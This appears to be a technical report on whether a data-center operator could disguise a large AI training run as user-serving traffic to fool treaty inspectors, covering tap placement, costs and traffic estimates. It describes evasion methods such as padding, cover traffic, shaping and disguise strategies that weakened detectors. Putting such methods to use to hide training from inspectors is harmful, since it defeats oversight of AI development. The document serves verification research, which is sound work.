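# Traffic padding and cover traffic: can AI training be made to look like user-driven serving?

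## The inspector's problem

Traffic padding and cover traffic disguise activity on a computer network by adding data that carry no message. Privacy tools use them to stop an eavesdropper from learning who is talking to whom, or what someone is reading. They may also matter for agreements on artificial intelligence, where the owner of a data center could use them to hide activity from an inspector who is authorized to monitor its traffic.

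Suppose several governments agree to limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, while leaving everyone free to run finished models for users. The agreement covers a facility with thousands of AI chips, whose operator declares that it does no training and only answers users' requests, which engineers call serving or inference. An inspector who walks through the building can learn little about whether this is true, because the same chips can do both jobs. The inspector can measure how much data moves along the cables, when, and in which direction, but reading the data would expose customers' private conversations and perhaps the operator's model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design in which the inspector receives only hashes, short codes computed from the data that conceal its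 content but allow a later check that the operator has produced the right records.

Could the operator train a large model in that building and make the traffic look like serving? (Much of the technical literature calls the operator the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".)

### How training and serving use a network

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). A backward pass then uses the prediction errors to compute a correction for every weight, and these corrections together are called the gradient. Finally, an optimizer update uses the gradient to change the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*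 that serving needs only the forward pass.

Large runs spread this work over many machines. In the usual arrangement, N groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different batch, so that each group *i* ends its backward pass with its own gradient *g*ᵢ. To keep the copies identical, all of them apply the average. In the simplest version of the method the update is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / N

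where *w* stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers are more elaborate but need the same average. No group can complete its update without hearing from the others, and this exchange is called gradient synchronization. The gradient holds one number per weight, whatever the text in the batch happened to be about. A standard run therefore sends much the same quantity of data over the same links at nearly equal intervals, day and night.

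Serving traffic instead rises and falls with the number of people sending prompts. The model reads a user's prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each. Chat services usually stream the tokens as they appear, so a reply leaves the building as a series of small messages that starts after the prompt and stops when the answer is complete. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes, far more than the token itself. Two copies of a model that are answering different users don't need to exchange anything.

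Serving also produces traffic inside the data center. A large model may need dozens of chips to hold a single copy, and those chips constantly exchange intermediate results in both serving and training. The two workloads differ in the traffic between copies. What the inspector sees also depends on the placement of the network tap, a device that copies or relays the traffic on a link. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes traffic between the data center and the outside world ("north-south", or external traffic) from traffic among the machines within it ("east-west", or interconnect traffic). User requests appear in the external traffic, and gradient synchronization appears mostly in the interconnect traffic.

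*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a test on two connected servers with four chips in all, in which training sent roughly 100,000 times as much data between the servers as serving did. The paper also lists cases where the difference is less clear. Loading a model onto the chips produces a burst of traffic even in an honest facility. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores, consists largely of the same computation as serving. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of weights, so it has much less data to synchronize. The contrast between regular training traffic and irregular serving traffic is clearest when a developer trains all the weights of a new model from scratch, which is also the kind of run that a limit on large training would most obviously cover.

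To pass off such a training run as serving, an operator would have to hide the regular exchange of data among its machines or give an innocent explanation for it. The operator would also have to generate the stream of questions and answers that a busy service would have at the edge of the facility, because a training run doesn't need users.

### Padding, cover traffic, shaping and website fingerprinting

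The vocabulary for such disguises comes from network security and privacy research.

Padding is dummy data added to real traffic to hide its size or pattern. If a server pads every reply to 1,500 bytes, an observer who sees only encrypted packets cannot tell a one-word answer from a 200-word one. Networks also use padding for reasons other than concealment. Ethernet, the standard technology for wired links, pads very short packets to a minimum length.

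Cover traffic consists of whole messages or streams sent only to make real activity hard to pick out. If an embassy transmits coded text around the clock, most of it meaningless, listeners can't tell from the traffic when it has something to report. In a data center, cover traffic might be scripted questions that the operator's own computers, rather than customers, send to the model to answer.

Shaping means controlling when data are sent and at what rate. The strictest form, constant-rate shaping, sends packets at a fixed rate regardless of the real load. For example, a sender might transmit one packet every ten milliseconds, using a dummy packet when no data are waiting and delaying data when there is too much to send at once. An observer of the link sees the same packet rate whether the sender is busy or idle.

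Website fingerprinting identifies which site someone is visiting from the size and timing of their encrypted traffic. A news page that loads sixty images produces different traffic from a login form, and an observer who has recorded both beforehand can match a new visit to one of them without decrypting anything. Researchers have spent two decades improving this attack and testing padding and cover traffic as defenses against it. They usually treat the observer as the bad actor. Here the observer is the inspector and the operator uses the defenses, but the technical contest is similar.

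### Where the idea of classifying workloads came from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early and detailed proposal for verifying rules on AI by monitoring computing hardware. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and developers would keep records good enough to show which training run had produced those weights. Governments would track the chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The scheme relied on what the chips held and did not use outward signs such as traffic. But Shavit also defined a type of opponent that matters for disguised traffic, the "covert adversary", who gains by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, which here means looking like an ordinary service.

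Proposals to enlist cloud companies introduced the idea of judging computing jobs by their outward signs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists measurements that a provider could use to judge what a customer is doing, including the data entering and leaving a cluster, which providers already meter and sometimes bill, and the amount, timing, source and destination of traffic between machines. Sorting computing jobs into types from such evidence is called workload classification. Even though the provider owns the equipment it monitors, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names robustness against deliberate gaming as an unsolved problem, since customers might add noise to their use of the hardware or divide a job among several accounts and providers.

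Workloads are harder to classify with confidence under agreements between states, because the owner of the equipment is itself under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a well-resourced government that is trying to deceive. They consider classification from external measurements, including power draw and the bandwidth in use within and between servers, and judge many of the methods "easily spoofable". For example, an operator could make training 20 percent slower so that it resembles serving, a slowdown they think a state would accept. They see two ways to make deception harder. One is temporary access to the operator's code, which lets an inspector confirm that the chips are serving a particular model, record the measurements, and later check that they have stayed close to that baseline. The other is an enforced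 cap on the bandwidth between a group of chips and the outside world, which they consider harder to fool than the other external measures.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives workload classification an even smaller role. It describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Classification is instead one of fifteen supplementary mechanisms, which the paper lists separately because they are either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention even when done well. The paper considers classification too coarse, since knowing that a job is training does not reveal whether it is a forbidden kind of training.

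That objection is weaker here than it first appears, because an agreement that limits large training runs and leaves serving alone requires only a coarse distinction. Baker and colleagues say in an appendix that for a rule restricting only development, it can be enough to establish how much computing goes to development and how much to other purposes. They mention classification by cloud providers as one way to do this. But while a cloud provider can report independently on its customer, a state that runs its own data center has no such independent observer on site. The narrower rule therefore removes the problem of coarseness but not the problem of deception. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only aggregate properties, such as the split between training and serving, would not be sufficient against covert development.

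*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that agreements regulating computation in data centers cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware and a data center that both sides trust. None of these authors would base an agreement on traffic patterns alone.

### The state of the evidence

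These assessments are mostly expert judgment, and there are few direct tests. There appears to be no published experiment in which someone trained a model on an AI cluster, used cover traffic to make the training look like serving, and measured whether an inspector could detect it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the closest network test. Besides ordinary training, they ran DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which machines work separately and synchronize only occasionally, here once every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut the total data sent between the two servers about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still far above the level of serving traffic, and a simple alarm threshold caught them. The experiment reduced the traffic but did not disguise it with padding or imitation users. The monitoring software also ran on machines that a real operator would control, which the researchers acknowledge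 is a weakness.

Studies of other signals have tested deliberate disguise more extensively. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and the rate of data transfer between the chip and its server. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy overall. They then built 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the rest. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads. These results all assume that the hardware prevents the operator from falsifying the readings.

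Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that assumption by clamping their own probe around the power cables of a single chip. They tried four ways of making training resemble serving, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A detector given no examples of the disguise in question still caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth scattered small LoRA updates through decoy serving. The detector caught it in 48 to 88 percent of recordings, and in at least 98 percent once they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an optimizer update. Scher and Thiergart imagined a 20 percent slowdown, so these results suggest that a convincing disguise may slow training more than they feared. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises on one chip, and a state would have time to look for others. The choice of detector matters too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre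 Power* (2026) deals with operators that break up the regular rhythm of training. At their larger budgets, seven of eight strategies hid a large share of runs from fixed detection methods, but almost no runs escaped a method designed to track the rhythm.

Results about power do not fully apply to traffic. To change a chip's power draw, an operator has to change the computation, which is why the disguises above slowed training so much. An operator can add dummy packets without changing the training computation if the network has spare capacity, so disguising traffic could slow training much less. However, padding can only add traffic, and the gradients still have to cross the network.

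There is no direct test of this question, so this report relies on three kinds of evidence. Measurements on AI clusters show how much regular traffic an operator would need to hide. Serving traces, which record when real users sent requests to working services and how long the requests and answers were, show what an imitation would have to match. The best evidence on what padding conceals and how much overhead it adds comes from studies of web privacy. Those studies mostly examined people loading web pages, which produces far smaller and briefer traffic than a training run.

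## Choosing where to measure

An AI data center contains several networks, and an inspector has to choose where to tap, anywhere from the public internet outside the site to the copper wiring inside a single rack. Traffic close to the chips reveals more about training, but it is faster, more expensive to capture and more sensitive to interference. A tap captures the traffic that crosses its level of the network, including traffic bound for higher levels, but misses traffic that stays below it.

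### Observing from outside the site

An inspector who cannot enter the building might measure traffic at the telecom carriers that serve it, or at internet exchanges, where carriers pass traffic to one another. The equipment for this already exists. Roughly 100 American carriers have installed one company's passive probe for lawful interception, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But carriers in another country answer to the state under inspection, so access would require that state's consent or espionage.

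Carriers can see the size, timing and addresses of encrypted packets. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) presents a method that uses only the gaps between tokens to identify which language model is answering, and finds that it still works on encrypted traffic. *MINT* (2026) analyzes packets captured during sessions with generative AI services and finds bursts on timescales from under a millisecond to more than ten seconds. The longest gaps reflect the service rather than the user's type of internet connection. A distant observer can therefore still detect some of a service's timing patterns.

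But this evidence is about services, while an inspector needs to know what a particular building is doing. Large providers answer users from many sites and carry the traffic between them on private networks. Cankaya notes that they usually end the user's encrypted connection at a relay point outside the data center, so a carrier near the user may never learn which building produced the answer. A training run inside one building doesn't send its gradients over any carrier's network. If a site with thousands of chips exchanged almost no data with the outside world, that would contradict a claim that it serves the public, but an outside observer could notice this only by monitoring every cable leaving the site.

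Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about remote methods in general. They include national intelligence among their six layers of verification because a state may be able to conduct it unilaterally, but they call its effectiveness unclear, and they treat satellite images and open-source information as weaker supplements. No one appears to have published a test of whether carrier traffic alone can distinguish a training site from a serving site.

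Purchase records might help a little. A design guide from Cisco, *Lenovo Hybrid AI 285 with Cisco Networking*, treats the network adapters that link GPUs in different servers as optional for pure inference, but recommends at least 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per GPU for training. A site without such adapters would be poorly equipped for a large training run. Finding them would be much weaker evidence of training, since operators also spread large models over many servers to serve them.

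### The building's edge and the front-end network

An inspector with site access can tap the fiber uplinks that leave the building. If data has no other way in or out, every instruction to the chips and every result must cross these few cables. The inspector can measure how much data moves in each direction, when, and to which addresses, and can arrange to check the prompts and answers themselves. The inspector can't see gradient synchronization at the uplinks unless a training run spans several sites.

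Cankaya bases the cost estimates on a standard product of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia Hopper chips. This group of servers costs about $12 million, including its share of the building, and later calculations use it as the reference unit. When serving users at full capacity, it would send out less than 1 Gb/s, which an ordinary 10 Gb/s network card can handle. A facility with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 Gb/s.

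Cankaya found no public data on the traffic that crosses the edge of an AI data center, and therefore priced taps for a hundred times the calculated serving traffic. The taps would need about 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, and about 150 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for tasks such as processing network data. These parts would cost $885,000, just under 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which uses the same servers. The estimate would be too low only if real edge traffic were more than a hundred times the calculated serving traffic. Cankaya's working paper lists whether it is that high as an open question.

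These figures, like those below for the other networks, cover only parts. They exclude the physical security that would stop an operator from running an unmonitored cable around the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for this security, including enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment, would cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored cluster. Guarding the edge taps could therefore cost far more than the taps.

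Published accounts differ on whether an inspector could read the traffic at the edge, and practice probably varies among operators. Cankaya's research note says the traffic is often already unencrypted there, because the provider has decrypted it at the relay point. Cankaya and colleagues instead describe packets that reach the building encrypted, where a gateway inside decrypts them. Their design avoids the problem by placing the tap behind the gateway. If the data are still encrypted there, the operator stores the keys and supplies them for checks after the sessions have ended. That would not work with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its keys secret even from the machine's owner.

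Checking a bandwidth limit requires measuring only the amount and rate of communication, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, so the content can stay encrypted. But encryption makes padding harder to find, because encrypted dummy data look the same as encrypted real data without the key.

The front-end network sits behind the gateway and distributes requests to individual servers. It also carries job instructions, diagnostics and administrators' remote logins. Tapping it lets the inspector attribute traffic to particular chips. A block of 2,000 chips that receives no prompts could go unnoticed in a total for the whole facility, but separate taps on each unit would expose it. For serving, Cankaya considers a monitored group of a few hundred chips large enough, because it can contain all the chips that share one copy of a model. To monitor a declared training run without tapping the internal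 networks, the inspector would need to treat all the machines in the run as one group.

Cankaya estimates that the parts for a front-end tap should cost well under 1 percent of the price of the unit it monitors. The tap has the same main blind spot as one at the edge. In some facilities, the front-end and storage networks share switches, so the inspector has to separate the two kinds of traffic or tap both.

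### Passive splitters and inline taps

An inline tap receives the signal on a cable and retransmits it. It can delay or alter traffic as well as record it, so it suits gateways that hash and re-time data. The added delay hardly matters at the edge, where a model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. A breakdown is more serious because it cuts the link. Cankaya estimates that a unit serving customers could earn about $100,000 a day, so the operator would insist on spare equipment.

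A passive tap is a piece of glass fiber that diverts some of the light to the inspector. It needs no power, adds no processing delay and cannot change the data, but it leaves a dimmer signal for the intended receiver. If a fraction *f* of the light continues to its destination, then

loss in decibels (dB) = −10 × log₁₀(*f*)

An even split therefore reduces the signal by 3.0 dB, while diverting 10 percent of the light reduces it by 0.46 dB and diverting 5 percent by 0.22 dB. Imperfections and splices can add another 0.3 dB. Fast links tolerate little loss. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a manufacturer's guide, lists a permitted loss of 12.5 dB for the 10-megabit Ethernet of 1982 and only 1.5 dB for a 100-gigabit standard of 2010. An even split alone would lose twice what the newer link permits, before any loss along the fiber.

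Suppliers make passive taps for faster links. Crook and Carpenter, in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, describe one from the glass company Corning. Whether a link can use such a tap depends largely on its fiber. Cankaya calculates that a tap can take 5 or 10 percent of the light from single-mode fiber, the usual choice for longer links. It can take only 5 percent from multimode fiber, a cheaper type common over short distances, and only if the cable runs directly between machines without patch panels.

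Even this may be optimistic for a large installation. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that some working links already receive much weaker light than others, and Cankaya expects that losing another half a decibel would cause noticeably more failures. The inspector's share of the light must also be strong enough to read. Nobody has yet shown that passive splitting works reliably at the latest link speeds under realistic conditions.

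### The storage network

Servers fetch models and datasets over a storage network, which some facilities keep physically separate from their other networks. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, describes a cluster with a dedicated 200 Gb/s network card for storage traffic. An inspector who taps such links can learn when servers load a model, which data they read, and when they save checkpoints, the snapshots that let a training run resume after a failure. Frequent checkpoints would suggest training, because a serving facility has little reason to write new model weights every few hours.

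The inspector could cover all of this traffic, but only by recording hashes and timestamps, because full copies would take at least as much storage as the facility has. Cankaya cites figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which storage traffic peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second but averages about 3, so several units could share processors. Processing and optical parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $60,000 per reference unit, or about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. (An appendix puts the share at 0.6 to 0.75 percent, but the parts it lists add up to the lower range.) If none of the storage links use suitable fiber, new transceivers would add almost $40,000.

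Nvidia is extending encryption to storage traffic too. As at the edge, the operator can keep the keys for later checks unless a trusted execution environment holds them. A more basic limitation is that servers have their own drives, and whatever a server reads from or writes to them never crosses the storage network. The configuration in Cisco's guide includes more than 15 terabytes in each server for local data.

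### Links between groups of servers

The links between groups of servers offer the most direct evidence of a large training run, because they carry its gradients. Engineers already use traffic patterns to find faults. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) explain in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that when one machine in a synchronized exchange falls behind, the healthy ones alternate between sending at full speed and sending nothing, and that Nvidia's switches can record this pattern at microsecond resolution. But the operator owns them, so an inspector would want an independent tap to confirm the switches' readings.

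The quantity of data rules out full capture. In Cankaya's example, the reference unit connects to other units through 8 switches with 64 ports each, running at 400 Gb/s:

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204,800 Gb/s

This capacity is more than 200,000 times the traffic that the unit would send to users. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and feeding the diverted light to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the inspector's equipment. Recording about 0.01 percent of the traffic this way would cost around $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent. Taps closer to the individual servers could raise the cost to 1.5 percent, mainly because those links often need new transceivers.

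Such a small sample can be enough because a training run is a large target. Cankaya and colleagues give the relevant formula for checking records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200, the probability is 96 percent, however many records there are. Likewise, if training traffic occupied a link 5 percent of the time, 60 independent random observations would have about a 95 percent chance of catching some. This works only if the operator cannot predict the observations and the inspector can recognize training traffic in a brief sample.

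Training is easiest to recognize on the links between units that each hold complete copies of a model. Serving leaves these links almost idle, so any sustained traffic on them needs an explanation. On links that serving also uses, the inspector has to examine the data being sent. Cankaya suggests that the operator label each transfer with its job, model layer and training step, so that a trusted machine can repeat part of the declared computation and compare the results.

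Most AI chips, including those from Google, Amazon and AMD, do not encrypt this traffic. Nvidia plans to encrypt more of it inside trusted execution environments, which would prevent such comparisons but not affect byte counts.

### Copper racks and large pods

Taps between groups of servers cannot detect a training run that fits inside one group, and these groups are getting larger. Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables, which an optical splitter cannot tap. An inspector would need either a device that reads and regenerates the electrical signal, adding about 60 nanoseconds or more at each hop, or a switch chip with a built-in monitoring port. Both require the manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects that production could not begin for at least a year.

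A single NVL72 rack is small for a large training run. Cankaya is more worried about its planned successor, NVL576, and asserts that one such rack could train a model that counts as frontier today, but does not calculate how long that would take. Even if a rack has enough memory to hold a frontier model, it may need far longer to train it than the thousands of chips that developers normally use. This blind spot is therefore more serious for smaller runs and for fine-tuning.

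Google's pods are a more immediate problem. Each pod joins more than 9,000 of the company's TPU chips, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap between pods. Some links within a pod are optical, but they send light both ways along the same fiber and through optical switches that already use up much of the signal loss the links can tolerate. Passive taps would therefore be difficult to fit without replacing the transceivers.

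Edge and storage taps remain useful because the chips in a rack or pod still need data and instructions from elsewhere, and a finished model is of little use until someone can run it. But if an operator declares that a 9,000-chip pod only serves users, the inspector cannot see gradients directly through those taps. The inspector has to check whether the visible requests and answers are enough to account for the pod's computing capacity.

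### How often to take a reading

A tap in the right place can still miss the regular bursts of training traffic if its readings are too far apart. Suppose each training step lasts five seconds and a link runs at 50 gigabytes per second for 0.2 seconds of every step. Readings every tenth of a second would show two full intervals followed by 48 empty ones. An average over 15 seconds would include three bursts and show a steady 2 gigabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw this in their two-server experiment, where bursts of training traffic appeared in 15-second readings as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes per second.

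A byte counter loses the rhythm in the same way but preserves the total. Because it only counts upward, the difference between two readings is the exact amount sent between them, however brief the bursts were. An instrument that checks the momentary rate every 15 seconds can miss a burst that falls between two checks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could exploit this gap in their rate alarm, and they rely on a second alarm that goes off when the total passes 2 gigabytes in an hour.

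An inspector needs at least two readings per cycle, and preferably several, to reveal a regular cycle. In tests by Khashab and colleagues, one training job took 0.67 seconds per step and another took 2.95 seconds. Readings every 0.1 seconds would show both cycles, while readings every 15 seconds would show neither.

Much finer measurements are possible. At 800 Gb/s, a 10-megabyte transfer takes 100 microseconds, and according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study of a GPU cluster, even tenth-of-a-second averages may smooth out short bursts. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes microsecond monitoring that detects disturbances too brief for standard network-management tools. An inspector would need this precision to study the shape of individual bursts, but not to find the repeating step of an ordinary training run.

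Storing the readings is easy, since an eight-byte counter on each of 256 links, recorded ten times a second, produces about 20 kilobytes per second. Operators may object more to the precision of the readings than to the storage, especially at the edge, where token timing can reveal which model is in use.

### Where to start

| Vantage point | Visible features | Cost of parts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
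| Carriers and internet exchanges | Packet size, timing and addresses | No published estimate | Everything inside the site, and traffic on private cables |
| Fiber uplinks at the building's edge | All external traffic, with content if the operator supplies keys | Under 0.01% of the facility | Synchronization inside the building |
| Front-end network | Requests, answers and job instructions for each group of chips | Well under 1% of each unit | Gradients on the separate interconnect |
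| Storage network | Model loading, data reads and saved checkpoints | About 0.3–0.5% | Drives inside the servers |
| Links between groups of servers | Volume and rhythm of synchronization, with samples of content | About 0.2–1.5% | Runs that fit inside one rack or pod |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges among the rack's own chips | No published estimate | Inaccessible without the manufacturer's help |

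The edge is the best place to start because it has few cables to cover, the taps cost little, and serving can tolerate the delay that inline equipment adds. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange already does something similar, using 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic for regulators. Edge taps also record the external traffic, which an inspector needs to judge whether a claimed service is real.

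Cankaya would add storage taps next and leave the interconnect until last, partly because optical switches may be in short supply. If the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, one optical switch per reference unit would require roughly 58,600 switches, and one forecast puts 2029 production at just over 50,000. However, there is a good case for measuring the links between units sooner to detect training disguised as serving, even if content sampling has to wait. An operator could run a real chat service on some of the chips and train on the rest, and the edge traffic would look normal. Byte counts from the interconnect could reveal the training without storing or reading the data.

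## Calculating how much traffic serving and training produce

To interpret a byte count from a network tap, an inspector needs to know how much traffic the declared work should produce. For a text service, that depends on how many tokens the chips generate each second and how many bytes the operator uses to send each token. For a training run, it depends mainly on the size of the gradient and the time between steps.

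### Serving

Cankaya derives the external traffic of the reference unit (32 servers with 256 GPUs) from production figures that DeepSeek has published. Each DeepSeek server holds eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Some servers read prompts, a stage that engineers call prefill, and others generate answers, which they call decode. On average a server reads about 73,700 tokens a second or generates about 14,800. One of DeepSeek's reading groups occupies 4 servers and one of its generating groups occupies 18. In roughly the same proportion, the reference unit would have 6 servers for reading and 26 for generating, and its output would be

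26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second

The packaging around each streamed token is typically JSON, a text format that labels every item of data. Cankaya's example needs 228 characters to deliver the single word "Hello", which suggests allowing about 250 bytes per token:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

Prompts need much less data than responses, because each prompt arrives whole in a single wrapper. At four bytes per token, the six reading servers would take in 6 × 73,700 × 4 bytes, or about 1.8 MB/s (14 megabits per second, the unit usually used to rate network equipment). A busy text service should therefore send out roughly fifty times as much data as it receives. Requests arrive unevenly, so measurements over short periods will vary around these averages. Cankaya also treats the total as a minimum for a unit at full capacity, because a data center may exchange larger amounts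 of other data with the outside world.

DeepSeek's daily totals provide a check on Cankaya's estimate. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the service read 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion over 24 hours in late February 2025. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own account, gives an average of 226.75 servers in use. Each server therefore generated about 8,600 tokens a second on average. At that rate, 32 servers would generate 274,000 tokens a second and produce 0.55 Gb/s of traffic. This is 29 percent below Cankaya's estimate because DeepSeek's users sent 3.6 tokens for every token they received. At the published speeds, reading that much input would occupy 13 or 14 of the 32 servers instead of 6. DeepSeek also used up to 278 servers at peak times and moved some to research and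 training at night, so an inspector should use the number of servers in service at each hour.

The type of chip affects traffic more than the mix of work does. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from a server with eight H100s. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports only 5,700 from a server with H20s, which have much less computing power. At these speeds, 26 generating servers would produce about 1.2 Gb/s of traffic with H100s and 0.3 Gb/s with H20s.

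### Reconciling the estimates

Other published estimates are more than ten times lower per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume two bytes per token and add nothing for packaging. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* assumes four bytes per token and adds a margin for packaging. It is a design brief from Lucid Computing, a company that wants to cap the traffic of serving clusters, and its figures come from an appendix that the company generated with an AI research tool.

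| Estimate | Output tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per token | Output per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | 1,500 | 250 | 376 kB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 | 2 | 20 kB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 1,400 | 4, plus packaging | 14–28 kB/s |

Cankaya counts 250 bytes per token, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin count 2. They also assume chips that generate tokens almost seven times as fast, which partly offsets the 125-fold difference in bytes. Both byte counts can be right, because two bytes are about enough to identify a token and the other 248 are formatting. An operator who sends each answer in one piece, or adds the JSON formatting at a gateway outside the monitored unit, will produce traffic nearer the lower figure.

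For a tap at the edge of a streaming chat service, 250 bytes is the better starting point, and the inspector can replace it with an average from a sample of real replies. The lower figures are more useful for setting a cap, because they show how little capacity a service needs if its operator packs data efficiently. None of these figures fits services that handle images. Lucid Computing calculates that prompts full of images could bring 30 to 60 MB/s into a rack of 72 GPUs, against 5 or 6 MB/s for text, so an honest service might receive far more data than it sends. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as the bare text from a language model, but the gap falls to less than a factor of ten when packaging is counted.

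### Training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin base their training estimate on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the size of its gradient is

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

Each group of machines that holds a copy of the model has to send and receive about this much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the average rate is

2 × 1.34 TB / 10 s ≈ 0.27 TB/s, or 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

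They round the training traffic to 10¹¹ bytes per second. For serving, 72 GPUs that each generate 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token produce 1.4 MB/s, which they round to 10⁶ bytes per second. The calculated ratio of training to serving traffic is therefore about 100,000, the same as in their test.

They offer ten seconds only as a reasonable order of magnitude, but it suits the reference unit well. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the cost of training a model of this size and design at about 250 billion operations per token. Lucid Computing assumes that each copy processes 4 million tokens per step and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, which for an H800 is 989 trillion operations a second. A step on 256 such chips would then take

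(4 × 10⁶ × 250 × 10⁹) / (256 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 9.9 seconds

The unit also has enough memory for one copy of the model and the extra data that training requires. DeepSeek trained the closely related DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips, the equivalent of eight reference units.

In such a run, the reference unit would exchange about 268 GB/s with the other units, 134 GB/s in each direction. This is about 2,800 times the 96 MB/s it would send to users if it were serving at full capacity. The ratio is smaller than 100,000 because Cankaya's figure for serving includes the JSON. But even if an operator filled all of the apparent user traffic with gradient data, sending one gradient would take nearly four hours.

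The same 268 GB/s is about 1 percent of the capacity of the links between units, so a training run would leave plenty of room for dummy data. The estimate is proportional to the bytes per weight and the steps per minute. But a larger model does not necessarily produce more traffic per chip, because its operator would spread each copy over more chips. For a hypothetical model with 60 trillion weights, Lucid Computing's figures imply about 350 GB/s for each rack of 72 GPUs.

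### The two-server experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their test in Microsoft's Azure cloud on two servers joined by an ordinary 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Each server had two A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. The researchers first fine-tuned (continued training) an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model for 400 steps on a large collection of web text. They then did the same with a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

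Both runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, though a separate comparison using five-minute averages shows about 1 GB/s. Each server stored only part of the weights and fetched the rest as needed, so the link carried weights as well as gradients.

When the researchers served Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the link carried about 10 kB/s on average, with brief spikes as requests arrived. An image generator that received one request every two seconds reached peaks of about 700 kB/s. A video generator produced less traffic because each five-second clip took so long to compute that the bursts were far apart. All three stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded. Loading exceeded that limit, so the researchers suggest permitting rare bursts or passing the weights through a server that the inspector trusts. They also note that loading moves data in only one direction, unlike gradient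 synchronization.

The low-communication method DiLoCo cut the total transfer for the Llama 3.1 training from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor recorded spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s with no traffic between them, instead of a steady 2 GB/s.

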